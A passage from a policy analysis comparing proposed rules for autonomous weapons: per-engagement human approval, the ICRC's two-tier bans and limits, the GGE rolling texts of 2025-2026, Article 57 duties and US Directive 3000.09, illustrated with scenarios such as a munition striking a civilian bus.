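> 4. Paragraph 1 does not prevent a weapon from intercepting incoming munitions while an operator supervises it and can stop it.

The table applies the clause and Welsh's two drafts to six weapons.

| Weapon | Illustrative clause | Draft A | Draft B |
|---|---|---|---|
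| Remotely piloted drone | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Ship's close-in defence gun, firing by itself | Allowed against munitions, under supervision | Exempt, if an officer can abort | Allowed |
| Radar-hunting loitering munition, with no approval after launch | Banned | Exempt | Allowed |
| Small drone that locks on for its last seconds | Allowed, if it keeps to the operator's target | Probably allowed | Allowed |
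| Strike that software recommends and a person approves | Allowed, if the person has current information | Allowed, if people set the criteria | Allowed, if people set the criteria |
| Anti-vehicle mine that a vehicle sets off | Banned | Exempt | Allowed |

Draft A, supposedly the strict one, would let all six weapons stay in service in at least some form. Its exemptions cover the three that would otherwise break its rule. The illustrative clause bans the loitering munition only in autonomous mode. The munition could stay in service with an approval step, but this needs a radio link, which a force attacking air defences may not be able to rely on. The clause also restricts the ship's gun more than Welsh's drafts do. Some guns of this kind can fire at aircraft and small boats as well as missiles, and an officer would have to approve any shot at an aircraft or boat.

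The small drone is harder to classify. Its operator picks a vehicle through the camera, and software steers the drone over the last few hundred metres, where jamming is often worst. The 2023 American directive classes this as semi-autonomous because the operator chose the target. Welsh, however, lists a homing torpedo as autonomous in engaging and relies on an exemption to permit it, and none of his exemptions mentions drones. The drone is legal under Draft A only if the operator's command to lock on counts as the officer's confirmation, which it probably does. If smoke then breaks the lock and the drone picks out a different vehicle, both Draft A and the illustrative clause would forbid the strike because nobody has approved the new target.

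Oddly, Draft B could be stricter than the per-engagement clause on software that recommends targets. The clause is satisfied once a properly informed person approves the strike, even if software found every target on the list. Both of Welsh's drafts forbid a weapon system from defining its own targeting criteria. A program that has learned from data what an enemy fighter looks like has arguably defined its own criteria, unless people have reviewed and approved them.

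But that prohibition applies only if the program counts as part of a weapon system. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes treating the whole software "kill chain", from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system in its own right. American bills use more direct wording. Senator Adam Schiff's HALO Act covers AI that identifies, recommends or prioritises targets, according to The Debrief's *We Must Act Now*. For its first five years, the House bill would require commanders to check AI-generated targets against a non-AI source.

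An anti-vehicle mine would violate the clause because the vehicle sets it off, but a mine that a soldier detonates after seeing the vehicle would be legal. Human Rights Watch points out that the treaty banning anti-personnel mines also excludes mines that a soldier detonates by remote control. Many states that gave up anti-personnel mines kept anti-vehicle ones, and they would probably insist on an exemption like Draft A's. The American directive excludes mines too. A drafter could defend the exemption by pointing out that the CCW already has a protocol on mines. It would still be awkward to exempt a device that may not be able to tell a tank from a bus while banning a munition that can recognise one type of radar.

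## The case for binding rules without approval of each engagement

The illustrative clause would ban a munition that hunts air-defence radars over open country as well as one that hunts people in a town, because both attack without a human approving each engagement. Supporters of the two-tier approach instead want to prohibit some autonomous weapons and restrict the rest, depending on what a weapon attacks, where it operates and for how long. The ICRC has the most developed version of this approach. Its representative, Gisel, stressed that it was not asking for a ban on all autonomous weapons (Al-Monitor, 2026), but he called bans on two categories essential.

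### What the ICRC would prohibit

One category is unpredictable weapons, whose operators cannot adequately anticipate the effects of using force. A commander who launches an autonomous weapon has to judge proportionality in advance by forecasting what it will do. Even a conscientious commander's forecast is worthless if nobody knows how the weapon will behave. For example, if a munition's software keeps learning in flight, the version choosing targets after an hour may differ from the one engineers tested. The ICRC's advocacy paper warns that AI makes weapons far less predictable, particularly AI that is "non-deterministic", meaning that the same input can produce different outputs.

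In August 2026 the ICRC defended a clause in the GGE's draft that prohibits using a weapon if its effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as IHL requires. It wanted to keep this clause together with requirements that weapons be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. Roughly, a weapon is traceable if investigators can reconstruct what it did, and explainable if people can understand why it did it. Whether a commander can foresee a weapon's effects depends on the surroundings, so the same weapon could be legal over empty sea and illegal over a town.

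The other category is weapons that target people directly. The ICRC's proposed clause would prohibit developing and using autonomous weapons that react to a person's presence, proximity or contact, or whose target profile represents a person. The clause resembles the Mine Ban Treaty's definition of an anti-personnel mine.

### Control through limits

All other autonomous weapons would be legal within limits. The table gives an example of each kind of limit the ICRC wants, using the earlier case of the commander who sends ten loitering munitions against an air-defence network.

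| Limit | Example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Type of target | One model of military radar | The target is unlikely to become civilian between launch and strike |
| Area | A valley that a drone has just surveyed | The commander knows roughly who lives near the possible targets |
| Duration | 40 minutes | Little can change before the last strike |
| Scale | Ten strikes at most | The commander can estimate the worst total harm |
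| Situation | No use in towns | Few civilians are likely to be nearby |
| Supervision | An officer who can call the munitions off | Someone can react if the facts do change |

Nobody approves any of the ten strikes, but a person has decided what the munitions may hit and considered the harm they could do. The ICRC told the UN Secretary-General that the principle of human control should guide the drafting of a treaty even if the treaty does not list it as a requirement. On this view, the limits together provide human control without a separate approval step.

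The limit on targets probably matters most. The ICRC would allow strikes only on objects that are military by nature. Other objects can become lawful targets through their use, purpose or location, and can later lose that status, as a bus may once it stops carrying troops. A human check just before the strike is valuable largely because it can catch such changes, so it adds less if the weapon can hit only objects that rarely change status.

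This approach also has a large practical advantage over requiring approval of each attack. It still works when the enemy jams the radio link, because the commander has made the main decisions before launch. But a family may drive past the radar just as the munition dives. Limiting the munition to a short search over a surveyed valley makes this unlikely but not impossible, and an operator with a clear view of the area might have waited.

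The ICRC's working paper does not specify how long a search may last or how large an area it may cover. One government could allow 20 minutes and another 20 hours, and both could say they had limited the duration. Treaties can contain such numbers, as the CCW's amended protocol on mines does in requiring at least 90 per cent of anti-personnel mines scattered from a distance to destroy themselves within 30 days. But no single time limit would suit both a search for warships in mid-ocean and a search for tanks near a village, so negotiators would have to set several limits or leave the choice to commanders. A rule requiring human approval of each engagement avoids the problem of setting these limits.

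### The rolling text in December 2025

The GGE on LAWS worked on a two-tier text from 2024 to 2026 under its Dutch chair, Ambassador Robert in den Bosch. The version of 18 December 2025 defines the weapons by their ability to "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator intervening, much as the text agreed in September 2026 does. The definition still covers a system used only to damage objects. *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), from the Lieber Institute at West Point, the US military academy, treats the capacity to select a target as the core of the definition.

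A later dispute over the definition concerned the timing of the human decision. According to a United Nations transcript, one delegation objected to adding the words "the moment of engagement" to an exclusion from the definition. It argued that what mattered was who determined the target, and that planners who had chosen a specific target had already made the critical judgement. Advocates of a late decision would disagree, since the facts can change after the planners choose.

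The central phrase in the December text is "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The text calls this necessary to ensure that the weapons' use and effects comply with international law, and lists five measures by which states should provide it:

- a responsible chain of command, in which a person assesses the legal obligations and gives due regard to ethics
- effects that the users can anticipate and control, with limits on the types of targets, duration, area and number of engagements
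- no significant change to the mission's parameters without human intervention, including through machine learning during the mission
- a way to deactivate the weapon in time "and/or" a mechanism that makes it destroy or disable itself
- a defined perimeter and a restriction to "military objects"

None of these measures requires a person to approve a strike, and because of the "and/or", they do not always require supervision either. For example, a munition that nobody can contact could comply if it destroys itself after an hour. The measures are therefore practical for a force that expects jamming, but they do not guarantee the supervision the ICRC wants.

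"Context-appropriate" is also looser than "meaningful". A government could argue that very little control is appropriate in the context of a fast-moving war. The five measures limit that argument, but they are worded as things that "should" be done, whereas certain uses are flatly prohibited.

Only one phrase was still in square brackets, which diplomats use to mark unsettled wording. It would have tied the definition to the scope of the CCW. But the group had accepted the rest only provisionally, and nothing would be final until everything was agreed. Disputes also continued over words that the text left out. In March 2026, Stop Killer Robots' *Box IV* (2026) asked states to restore the terms predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability. The July draft included them, and the ICRC defended them in August, but they were dropped in September.

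### What changed in September 2026

On 3 September, the chair presented a revised draft without a paragraph under which states would have refrained from making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring weapons that cannot comply with IHL. According to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript of the session, he explained that some delegations rejected the word "shall" because it sounded like a treaty. Replacing it with "should" might have weakened obligations that states already had, so he left the matter for possible future negotiations. Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion, and Armenia wanted the text to address transfers. Switzerland called the draft a minimum basis for going further and warned that more deletions could endanger the whole package.

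More deletions followed before the group adopted its report by consensus. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) lists four changes and identifies Russia and the United States among the states that weakened the text. The final version

- omits references to design and development
- covers only IHL, where the earlier text covered all international law
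- drops the mention of ethical considerations
- omits predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability

Austria later complained that a few delegations had brought "partly fundamental changes" at the last minute, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting.

The report kept a definition of the weapons, restrictions on systems that cannot comply with the law, and the principle that compliance requires human control and judgement. Human Rights Watch still considered it a sufficient foundation for negotiations. But the cuts remove much of what the two-tier approach would add to existing law. Commanders can apply a rule about foreseeable effects, but engineers also need design standards, which the deleted requirements for predictability and reliability would have helped provide. Leaving out human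 rights law matters if police acquire these weapons, because IHL applies only in armed conflict.

The ICRC had warned about this before the session. It wanted to add a ban on weapons that target people and a rule limiting targets to objects that are military by nature, so that the text would not "merely restate the provisions of IHL". Earlier versions of the rolling text had included the limit on targets, according to the ICRC, although the December version used the term "military objects", which could arguably include a civilian lorry that an army was using. The July draft had no such limit.

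According to the United Nations transcript, Turkey took the narrower interpretation, saying that the references to control and human judgement set no legal standards beyond existing IHL and that "must" in the text reflected obligations states already had. A treaty that closely followed the September report would change very little if everyone read it as Turkey did. The ICRC's additions make the case for the two-tier approach much stronger.

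### The campaigners' objections

Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of groups that campaign for a treaty, supported the GGE's rolling text as a starting point but objected to much of its content. In *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026), the coalition complains that states have not dealt with weapons that target people. It also fears that states will downplay the wider importance of meaningful human control as discussions focus on compliance with the law. In the rolling text, human control is a means of obeying the law. The campaigners believe it also has moral value, and they would want it even if a machine could follow every rule.

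In *Box IV*, the coalition argued that realistic simulations can indicate how simpler, deterministic weapons will behave but cannot reliably test more complex systems. It thinks many of these complex systems could never be under meaningful human control. It also objected to the word "significant" in a clause requiring legal review of modifications that have a significant impact on targeting, because a government could decide that a software update was too minor to review.

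If the coalition is right about simulations, the ICRC's proposed ban on unpredictable weapons could cover a large share of the AI weapons that armies are now developing. Its reach would depend largely on how much predictability it required. A strict standard might restrict AI weapons more than a per-engagement rule would, because a per-engagement rule would let a person approve a strike by a system whose behaviour nobody fully understands.

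Article 36, a British group that scrutinises weapons, told the GGE that "meaningful human control" and "context-appropriate human judgement and control" are both "overarching shorthand" and need more specific obligations to give them substance, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*. Limits on targets, area and time are obligations of this kind.

The Stop Killer Robots coalition does not seek to require human approval of each engagement for every autonomous weapon. Its 2026 demands are for a ban on weapons that target people and for rules on meaningful human control. Its position is easy to mistake for support for a per-engagement rule because its *Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) defines the weapons by a period after activation in which they can apply force "without any additional human approval".

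### A ban on weapons that target people

On 3 December 2026, about two weeks after the CCW conference ended without ordering treaty talks, the ICRC's Humanitarian Law & Policy Blog published *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026). The post calls on states to return to the specific ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons that they had left out, and describes it as urgent because machines should not decide who lives or dies. An August post on the same blog, *The machines must not choose who dies* (2026), had argued that automated force would fall hardest on the people least able to build or resist it.

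The legal case for such a ban is that it is hard to recognise who may be attacked. Attacking a soldier becomes unlawful the moment he surrenders or collapses from a wound. The ICRC points out that a person's status can change quickly and that the signs of a change depend heavily on context. A man with raised arms, for example, may be surrendering or climbing a wall. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic combat situation in which autonomous weapons could target people without a significant risk of violations. These include breaches of the rule against denying quarter, which forbids fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors.

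In a 2019 policy note, *Targeting people*, Maya Brehm of Article 36 makes a similar argument about civilians. Detecting a gun is not enough to identify its holder as a lawful target, even with data on clothing, gestures and location, because civilians carry guns too. She compares this with American "signature strikes", drone attacks on groups of unidentified men who matched a pattern of behaviour. Critics found that the patterns fitted the legal categories badly and left civilian men of military age with less protection, even though people took part in the targeting. Stop Killer Robots argues that engineers can reduce bias in targeting software but cannot eliminate it.

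Brehm warns that if the weapons could be used only where there are no civilians, an army might clear an area and then treat anyone still there as an enemy. People who could not or would not leave would in effect have to prove that they were civilians, even though the law presumes that they are in cases of doubt.

The ICRC is also concerned about the use of these weapons outside war. Human rights law allows police to use force only when absolutely necessary and as a last resort, and a weapon that fires on detecting a person would probably violate that standard. Armed groups and criminals might also acquire such weapons. The ICRC's clause covers developing and using them but, surprisingly, does not mention possessing or transferring them, even though transfers are one way they would spread.

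For weapons that target people, the ban would have almost the same effect as a per-engagement rule, since both would allow only those whose operators choose the person or group to be attacked. The two proposals differ mainly over weapons that target objects, where the arguments for human approval are generally weaker and the practical drawbacks often greater. Under the ban, a ship's gun could go on intercepting missiles without a special exemption, and a munition could search for and attack radars without a radio link. People who support the per-engagement rule mainly to keep machines from choosing human targets would get most of what they want from the ban.

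Brehm cites several precedents for a ban on using autonomous weapons against people: the bans on exploding bullets and blinding lasers, the stricter treatment of anti-personnel mines, and the customary rule against using incendiary weapons on people. These all distinguish between using a weapon against people and using it against objects. She also reports that a 2019 German army paper suggested that prohibiting certain lethal anti-personnel systems would be enough to prevent undesirable weapons.

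### People inside or near the target

Brehm rejects the German view because weapons aimed at objects also kill people. A warship may have 200 sailors aboard, and a munition programmed to recognize warships can kill them even though its target profile does not represent a person. The crew of a damaged tank may be trying to surrender when a munition arrives, and civilians may be standing next to a targeted radar. A ban on weapons that target people would not prevent these deaths, while requiring approval of each engagement would at least give an operator a chance to notice the people at risk.

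Armies might also target objects as substitutes for people. A force could program a munition to attack pickup trucks or motorcycles because fighters often use them, which would put farmers at risk too. The ICRC's clause covers profiles that "otherwise" represent people, which might include a mobile phone someone carries but probably not a truck. The ICRC's proposal to limit targets to objects that are military by nature would close this gap, since an ordinary pickup truck is not one. The anti-personnel ban is therefore considerably weaker without this limit, although the limit would not protect a tank's crew.

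With both additions, the ICRC's rules would produce different results from the illustrative clause for three of the six weapons. The radar-hunting munition would become legal within limits on area, time and scale, provided someone could supervise it and switch it off. The ship's gun could fire by itself at warships and military aircraft as well as missiles, but not at a small boat that might be civilian. An anti-vehicle mine would be legal only if it could distinguish a tank from a bus, unless negotiators left mines to the protocol that already covers them.

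## The case that no new treaty is needed

Governments that oppose a new treaty mostly accept that autonomous weapons need limits, but they think existing law already provides them. States widely agree that the law is "technologically neutral", according to the Lieber Institute's *Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict* (2025), so the rules on attacks apply whether a person or an AI system carries out the attack. In *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict*, Jensen (2020) quotes a colleague as saying that the ban on attacking civilians is the same for swords, muskets, bombers and robots.

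The law of war is neutral about technology, so it applies to a loitering munition. A commander's duties after launching one and losing sight of it depend mainly on Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, which sets out the precautions an attacker must take. The United States has not joined the Protocol, but Schmitt and Thurnher, who both taught at the US Naval War College, regard the article as customary law, which would bind the United States anyway.

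### Who must do what under Article 57

The article names the people responsible for some of its duties but not for others.

| Clause | Duty | Who must perform it |
|---|---|---|
| 57(1) | Take constant care to spare civilians in military operations | Not specified |
| 57(2)(a)(i) | Do everything feasible to verify that targets are military | "Those who plan or decide upon an attack" |
| 57(2)(a)(ii) | Choose weapons and tactics that keep civilian harm low, as far as feasible | The same people |
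| 57(2)(a)(iii) | Refrain from launching an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive | The same people |
| 57(2)(b) | Cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or the harm would be excessive | Not specified |
| 57(2)(c) | Warn civilians whom an attack may affect, unless circumstances do not permit | Not specified |
| 57(3) | Where several targets offer a similar advantage, attack the one that endangers civilians least | Not specified |

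The people who "plan or decide" on an attack may be different from those who fire. When states negotiated the Protocol in the 1970s, Switzerland objected that the phrase might burden junior officers with decisions that belonged to their superiors, and said it would apply the duties only to high commands. Afghanistan, Austria, the Netherlands and Sweden had similar concerns. But a 1987 commentary quoted by Jensen records that a very large majority wanted a single provision for every situation, including close combat, where a junior officer may have to decide the fate of civilians. The phrase can therefore cover both a general and a lieutenant in the same attack.

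Jensen concludes that the law spreads these duties along the chain of command. He borrows an example from the researcher Merel Ekelhof, in which a fighter pilot attacks a position in bad weather. Specialists, including a lawyer, have checked the target and loaded its details into the aircraft's computer. The pilot can't see the target and does no legal analysis, relying instead on the mission's planners and the bomb's guidance. Attacks like this are routine, so the law evidently does not require a fresh judgement from whoever releases the weapon.

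The example supports a narrower conclusion than Jensen needs. The pilot did not judge the particular target, but someone else had. When a munition searches for its own targets, people have approved only a type of target, and nobody has looked at the object it hits.

### Judgement before launch

Schmitt and Thurnher accept that proportionality and precautions call for human judgement, and in 2013 they doubted that machines would soon be capable of it. But they argue that people can exercise that judgement earlier than they do with other weapons.

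People can do some of the weighing of civilian risk against military advantage during programming. For instance, they might decide that destroying an enemy tank in an intense war justifies a risk to one civilian at most. Engineers would set that limit in the software, and the weapon would hold its fire or signal for guidance if its sensors indicated a greater risk. The limit could rise when tanks are massed together, because each tank then poses a greater threat, and fall when a tank is driving away from the front. A commander might adjust it before launch or, with a working radio link, during the flight.

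The decisive judgement comes when the commander orders the launch. Schmitt and Thurnher expect the commander to understand the weapon's physical abilities and the values built into its software, and to decide whether it will perform lawfully in that place at that time. A court would ask whether that decision was reasonable. They add that the longer a weapon operates after a human last programmed it, the greater the chance of results the commander did not foresee, and the less reasonable the decision to use it generally becomes.

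So the pre-launch reading could still rule out a two-day search over a town while allowing a ten-minute search over a battlefield. The software's limit on civilian risk also works only if the munition's sensors can count the civilians. If they cannot detect passengers through the roof of a bus, the software cannot check whether an attack would exceed the limit.

Jensen goes further, arguing that Article 57 prescribes an analysis but does not require a human to perform it. In his view, the standard should be the "best application possible" rather than the "best application humanly possible". On this reading, the law would allow software to weigh civilian harm if it could one day do so as well as a commander can.

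Leaving the whole analysis to software is hard to reconcile with what states have agreed. In 2019 the GGE concluded by consensus that IHL places obligations on states, parties to conflicts and individuals, "not machines". It also concluded that complying with the law requires human beings to make "certain judgements in good faith" based on the information they have. Neither conclusion specifies when people must make these judgements, so both allow people to make them before launch.

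### Duties that continue after launch

The ICRC published its opposing reading in October 2025 and reissued it in March 2026 with a new summary. The ICRC holds that Article 57 binds people throughout an attack. Commanders must gather up-to-date information until the launch and, as far as feasible, during the attack. Advance instructions are not enough on their own, because the duty to cancel or suspend an attack continues after they are given. In the ICRC's view, technical features such as a self-deactivation mechanism do not by themselves satisfy the duty to take precautions. The ICRC also cites the duty to cancel as the legal basis for its proposal that supervisors be able to switch these weapons off.

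Much of the disagreement is about the word "feasible", which means practically possible in the circumstances, taking both humanitarian and military considerations into account. A commander cannot feasibly cancel an attack by a munition that has no radio. But the ICRC argues that using an autonomous weapon cannot excuse failing to take a precaution that another available weapon would have made possible. If a piloted drone could have carried out the attack, the commander may have had to use one instead.

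Schmitt and Thurnher think existing law forbids using an autonomous weapon where a human-controlled one would cause less civilian harm, unless the human-controlled weapon would be less likely to succeed or would put its operator at significant risk. They argue that this duty restricts autonomous weapons considerably and that critics of the weapons tend to overlook it.

### A bus at 13:00

A commander launches a munition at 12:00 to spend two hours searching a stretch of road for enemy troop carriers. At 13:00 a bus full of civilians turns onto the road. The bus looks much like a troop carrier to the munition's sensor, and the munition destroys it.

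If buses use the road every day, existing law is enough, at least on paper, to prohibit the launch under either reading. The ICRC would classify it as an indiscriminate attack because the commander could reasonably expect civilian vehicles to trigger strikes. Under Schmitt and Thurnher's test, a reasonable commander would not have relied on this munition on this road for two hours.

The result is less certain if the road has been closed for weeks and the bus is carrying people out of a village that came under fire that morning. The launch could be lawful on the pre-launch reading if the commander had checked the road as far as was feasible, perhaps by sending a surveillance drone first. The ICRC would also ask whether the commander knew that a bus could set off the munition, because it considers activating a weapon indiscriminate if the user does not know what other objects could trigger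 it in those circumstances.

After 13:00 the radio link matters most. If an operator sees the bus in time, the duty to cancel applies on both readings. If the munition has no link, nobody could act on a scout's report of the bus at 13:01. The ICRC might then challenge the commander's choice of weapon, saying that one with a link was feasible. Under Schmitt and Thurnher's exceptions, a force facing heavy jamming could usually reply that a linked weapon was less likely to succeed.

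Jensen's requirement may be the strictest here. He concedes that nobody can call back a missile or a shell, but holds that every autonomous weapon must be able to cancel or suspend an attack in response to evidence from outside or from its own sensors. A munition that has no communications link and cannot recognise a civilian bus could use neither source, so on his account no state could lawfully field it.

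Suppose a careful commander uses a well-tested munition that can usually tell buses from troop carriers, but it mistakes a bus for a troop carrier while out of contact. The attack would probably not violate existing law on either reading. The commander's army could still hold an inquiry, discipline people or change its procedures without proving criminal intent. Jensen reports that the legal scholar Laura Dickinson considers this kind of administrative accountability neglected.

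A per-engagement rule would have required an operator to look at the bus before the munition attacked. Article 57 does not require this, even on the ICRC's reading, because the ICRC accepts that users of autonomous weapons make their legal assessments before activation. Opponents of the protocol are therefore right that it would change the law rather than clarify it. That doesn't make the change a bad idea, so the case against it also has to rest on policy.

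### Whether a ban is premature

Schmitt and Thurnher argued in 2013 that a ban was premature because "no such weapons have even left the drawing board". They meant weapons that operate without supervision, and put ship defences and Israel's Iron Dome in a separate group. The premise is now out of date. The ICRC says weapons with increasingly autonomous functions are a fact of today's conflicts, and notes a trend towards using them against more kinds of target and in more situations.

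A weaker version of the argument still holds, that states should not give up a technology before they understand what it can do. Schmitt and Thurnher add that the ban on blinding lasers, which campaigners often cite as a precedent, required states to give up unusually little. States could keep lasers that dazzle temporarily, which generally serve the same military purpose. The precedent is weaker than it looks because autonomy has no substitute that works as well when the enemy jams radio links.

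But governments can put off a treaty indefinitely by arguing that it is too early for one. Before anyone has a weapon, they can say that too little is known about it, and once they have it, they are reluctant to give it up. Thirteen years after Schmitt and Thurnher wrote, a government that still considers rules premature should be able to say what evidence it is waiting for.

### Whether machines would spare civilians

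The strongest policy argument against a ban is that it could increase civilian deaths. Schmitt and Thurnher make this argument in legal terms. Suppose an autonomous weapon could destroy a target while putting one civilian at risk, and the best human-controlled weapon would put three at risk. If three is not excessive for that target, an attacker barred from using the autonomous weapon could lawfully make the more harmful attack.

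They give several reasons why an autonomous weapon might be safer than a crewed one. It might have better sensors or carry non-lethal weapons that crewed systems lack. An army can also risk losing a machine, so the weapon could hold its fire until someone shot at it, which would reveal who was a combatant. Masahiro Kurosaki, whom Jensen cites, argues that if autonomous weapons reduced civilian deaths, the Martens Clause's "principles of humanity", which campaigners invoke against these weapons, would count in their favour.

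On this argument, human control matters only as a means to an end. Paul Ney, then the Pentagon's top lawyer, said in 2019 that there was "nothing intrinsically valuable about manually operating a weapon system", according to Jensen. Anyone who accepts the argument from dignity will disagree, no matter how good the machine's record is.

Even if its premises are accepted, the argument is stronger against a complete ban than against a per-engagement rule. The rule would forbid a weapon to use force without a person's approval, but it would still let software block a strike that a person had approved. If the software detected a child-sized figure beside a target, it could block the strike and require the operator to look again. Two checks might well prevent more mistakes than either alone. The rule would lose the benefits of autonomy only where a person's approval comes too late, cannot reach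 the weapon, or makes the decision worse.

Schmitt and Thurnher described possibilities in 2013 but did not present measurements. Whether the weapons spare civilians depends on how armies set them, since armies can raise an adjustable limit on civilian risk as well as lower it.

### The duty to review new weapons

Opponents of a new treaty also point to Article 36 of Additional Protocol I. A state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon must determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". Schmitt and Thurnher think that customary law also obliges states outside the Protocol to review new weapons before using them. American policy requires a review of an autonomous weapon before formal development and another before the armed forces field it.

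The US Air Force's version of the review, as they describe it, has three main questions:

- Does a specific rule prohibit or restrict the weapon?
- Would it cause superfluous injury?
- Can users direct it at a specific military objective?

Reviewers consider the weapon's intended use and generally leave out proportionality and precautions, which depend on the circumstances of each attack. The munition that destroyed the bus would probably pass review, because an army could use it lawfully on a battlefield without civilians. Schmitt and Thurnher themselves doubt that the reviews will impede autonomous weapons as a class.

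Reviews can still identify weapons that nobody could use lawfully, and they can lead to restrictions on others. The ICRC thinks a rigorous process should already produce many of the limits it wants states to put in a treaty. But a reviewer must be able to predict what a weapon will do, and software that learns can make an earlier review obsolete. The ICRC therefore calls for a new review whenever learning changes how a weapon selects or engages targets. It is unclear how a legal office could keep reviewing a weapon whose software changes every week.

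Jensen admits that states do not always strictly observe the duty to review weapons. Each state also reviews its own weapons and usually keeps the results to itself. Two states can therefore apply the same article to the same munition and reach opposite conclusions without knowing that they disagree. The ICRC considers such differences over what existing law requires a main reason to write more specific rules.

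### The draft articles of 2023

Australia, Canada, Japan, the Republic of Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States submitted the most detailed alternative to new law, *Draft articles on autonomous weapon systems* (2023), to the GGE. The paper's last article provides that the draft articles "neither create, nor authorize derogation from, any legal obligation", although the paper is laid out like a treaty, with seven articles and many uses of "must".

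The first article covers design. States must not design autonomous weapons to target civilians, to cause civilian harm that is invariably excessive, or to carry out engagements for which commanders and operators would not be responsible. They may develop only weapons whose effects users can anticipate and control as the law requires. Measures meant to help with this include testing, legal review, and the "consideration" of limits on target types, duration, area and scale. The ICRC wants to make much the same limits compulsory, but under this article a state could consider them and decide against them.

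Other articles in the draft restate the law on attacks. A commander must intend to strike "specific or potential targets" that are military objectives. The word "potential" allows a search for targets that nobody has identified yet, so the draft rejects a rule requiring a human decision for each engagement. Soldiers who rely on an autonomous function to pick targets must do so in good faith and with due diligence. Whether that reliance is lawful may depend on how well the function is expected to perform, what the alternatives are and how urgent the situation is.

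The draft would be a useful checklist for the commander who launched at 12:00. It advises commanders to consider all the relevant information they have, which may include whether civilians will be in the area while the weapon is operating. That would direct the commander's attention to the bus timetable. But the draft lists monitoring the weapon only among the precautions that commanders "may" find feasible, so a munition that nobody watches after launch could comply.

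The draft also contains the argument about sparing civilians. Under it, commanders may need to consider using an autonomous weapon when doing so could be a feasible precaution. Following this reasoning could one day oblige a well-equipped army to use autonomous weapons in some attacks, which is nearly the opposite of what supporters of the protocol want.

### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

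Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, sets American policy on these weapons, and the U.S. Department of Defense last updated it in January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). Its central rule is that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. The people who authorise or operate the weapons must also follow the law of war and the rules of engagement, and the weapons must have performed suitably under realistic conditions.

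According to an article in War on the Rocks, the directive does not prohibit any type of autonomous weapon. It mainly sets procedures. Schmitt and Thurnher describe the 2012 version, under which a weapon outside the categories already permitted needed approval from two under secretaries and the country's most senior military officer before formal development, and senior approval again before fielding. This makes three officials responsible for the decision, which may discourage careless projects, but the directive doesn't tell them when to refuse.

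Commentators disagree about what "appropriate" human judgement requires. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* says that in practice commanders and operators must be able to understand, intervene in and override a weapon. A War on the Rocks article places the human judgement before deployment and calls talk of a "loop" misleading, since even many conventional weapons have no continuous oversight. It recommends that the United States prepare to fight in the Indo-Pacific without reliable communications. A munition that loses contact after launch would comply on this interpretation but probably not on the Lieber Institute's. Because informed interpretations differ this much, the rule leaves most of the decision about what is appropriate to whoever applies it.

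Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* roughly equates the Pentagon's semi-autonomous weapons with a human in the loop and its operator-supervised weapons with a human on the loop. The Pentagon's directive permits both, along with weapons that have no supervisor, so it regulates how officials approve each kind of weapon but does not make approval of each strike the norm.

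The directive is also easy to change. The presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to issue an update and requires a review every year after that, according to CSIS. The deadline fell in early September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version. The Senate Armed Services Committee has endorsed a bill that would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law, as Liang reports. If the bill passed, the Pentagon could no longer drop the phrase on its own, though it could presumably still decide what counts as appropriate.

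### Russia's position

Russia has argued in submissions to the GGE and the UN Secretary-General that existing IHL needs no adaptation for autonomous weapons. It opposes both a binding instrument and a moratorium. It accepts that people should keep control of these weapons but wants each state to choose the form of control.

Russia's position differs from the American one more in practice than in principle. The United States and its allies have written down what careful use would involve, so critics can check an attack against that list, which they can't do when each government sets its own standard. Russia's argument that current law is enough would also be more persuasive if Russian forces had a better record of obeying that law in Ukraine, where UN investigators have documented repeated attacks on civilians.

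### Expert manuals and political declarations

States that want more clarity without a treaty could turn to an expert manual, in which independent specialists would write down the rules they believe already apply to autonomous weapons and explain each in a commentary. The usual model is the *Tallinn Manual*, which does this for cyber operations. Schmitt edited it, and Jensen was among the experts who wrote it.

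A manual could address questions the GGE has left open, such as when an attack by a loitering munition begins, or whether it has "become apparent" that a target is a bus if only the munition's sensor has registered it. The experts writing it would not need every government's consent, so one hostile delegation could not block them. Military lawyers use such manuals when they draft instructions for their own forces, and a good one might change what commanders do sooner than a treaty could.

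It would not necessarily favour the pre-launch reading. In passages that Jensen quotes, the *Tallinn Manual* interprets constant care as requiring "situational awareness at all times, not merely during the preparatory stage". If an operator monitoring a target network notices a material change, the commander must be told as soon as possible. These passages concern cyber operations, but if applied to a munition over a road, they would support the ICRC's position more than Schmitt and Thurnher's.

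The weakness of a manual is that the experts who write it can only describe the law. Where states disagree, the experts must either record the disagreement or take a side, and any government they side against can ignore them. They could not create a rule requiring a human decision for each engagement, because Article 57 contains no such rule on either reading.

Political declarations show what states are willing to promise, but they are not legally binding. The best known is the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023. More than 50 states have endorsed it, but Russia and China have not. It calls for legal reviews, testing, training and the ability to deactivate systems that behave in unintended ways, but it does not require approval of each strike.

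Critics object that such measures have not constrained the states that matter most. Russia has stayed outside the declaration, and the United States wrote it largely to match policies it already had. It is hard to name a weapon that any major power has given up because of a declaration or a set of draft articles. (Restraint would be difficult to see from outside, so this is weaker evidence than it sounds.)

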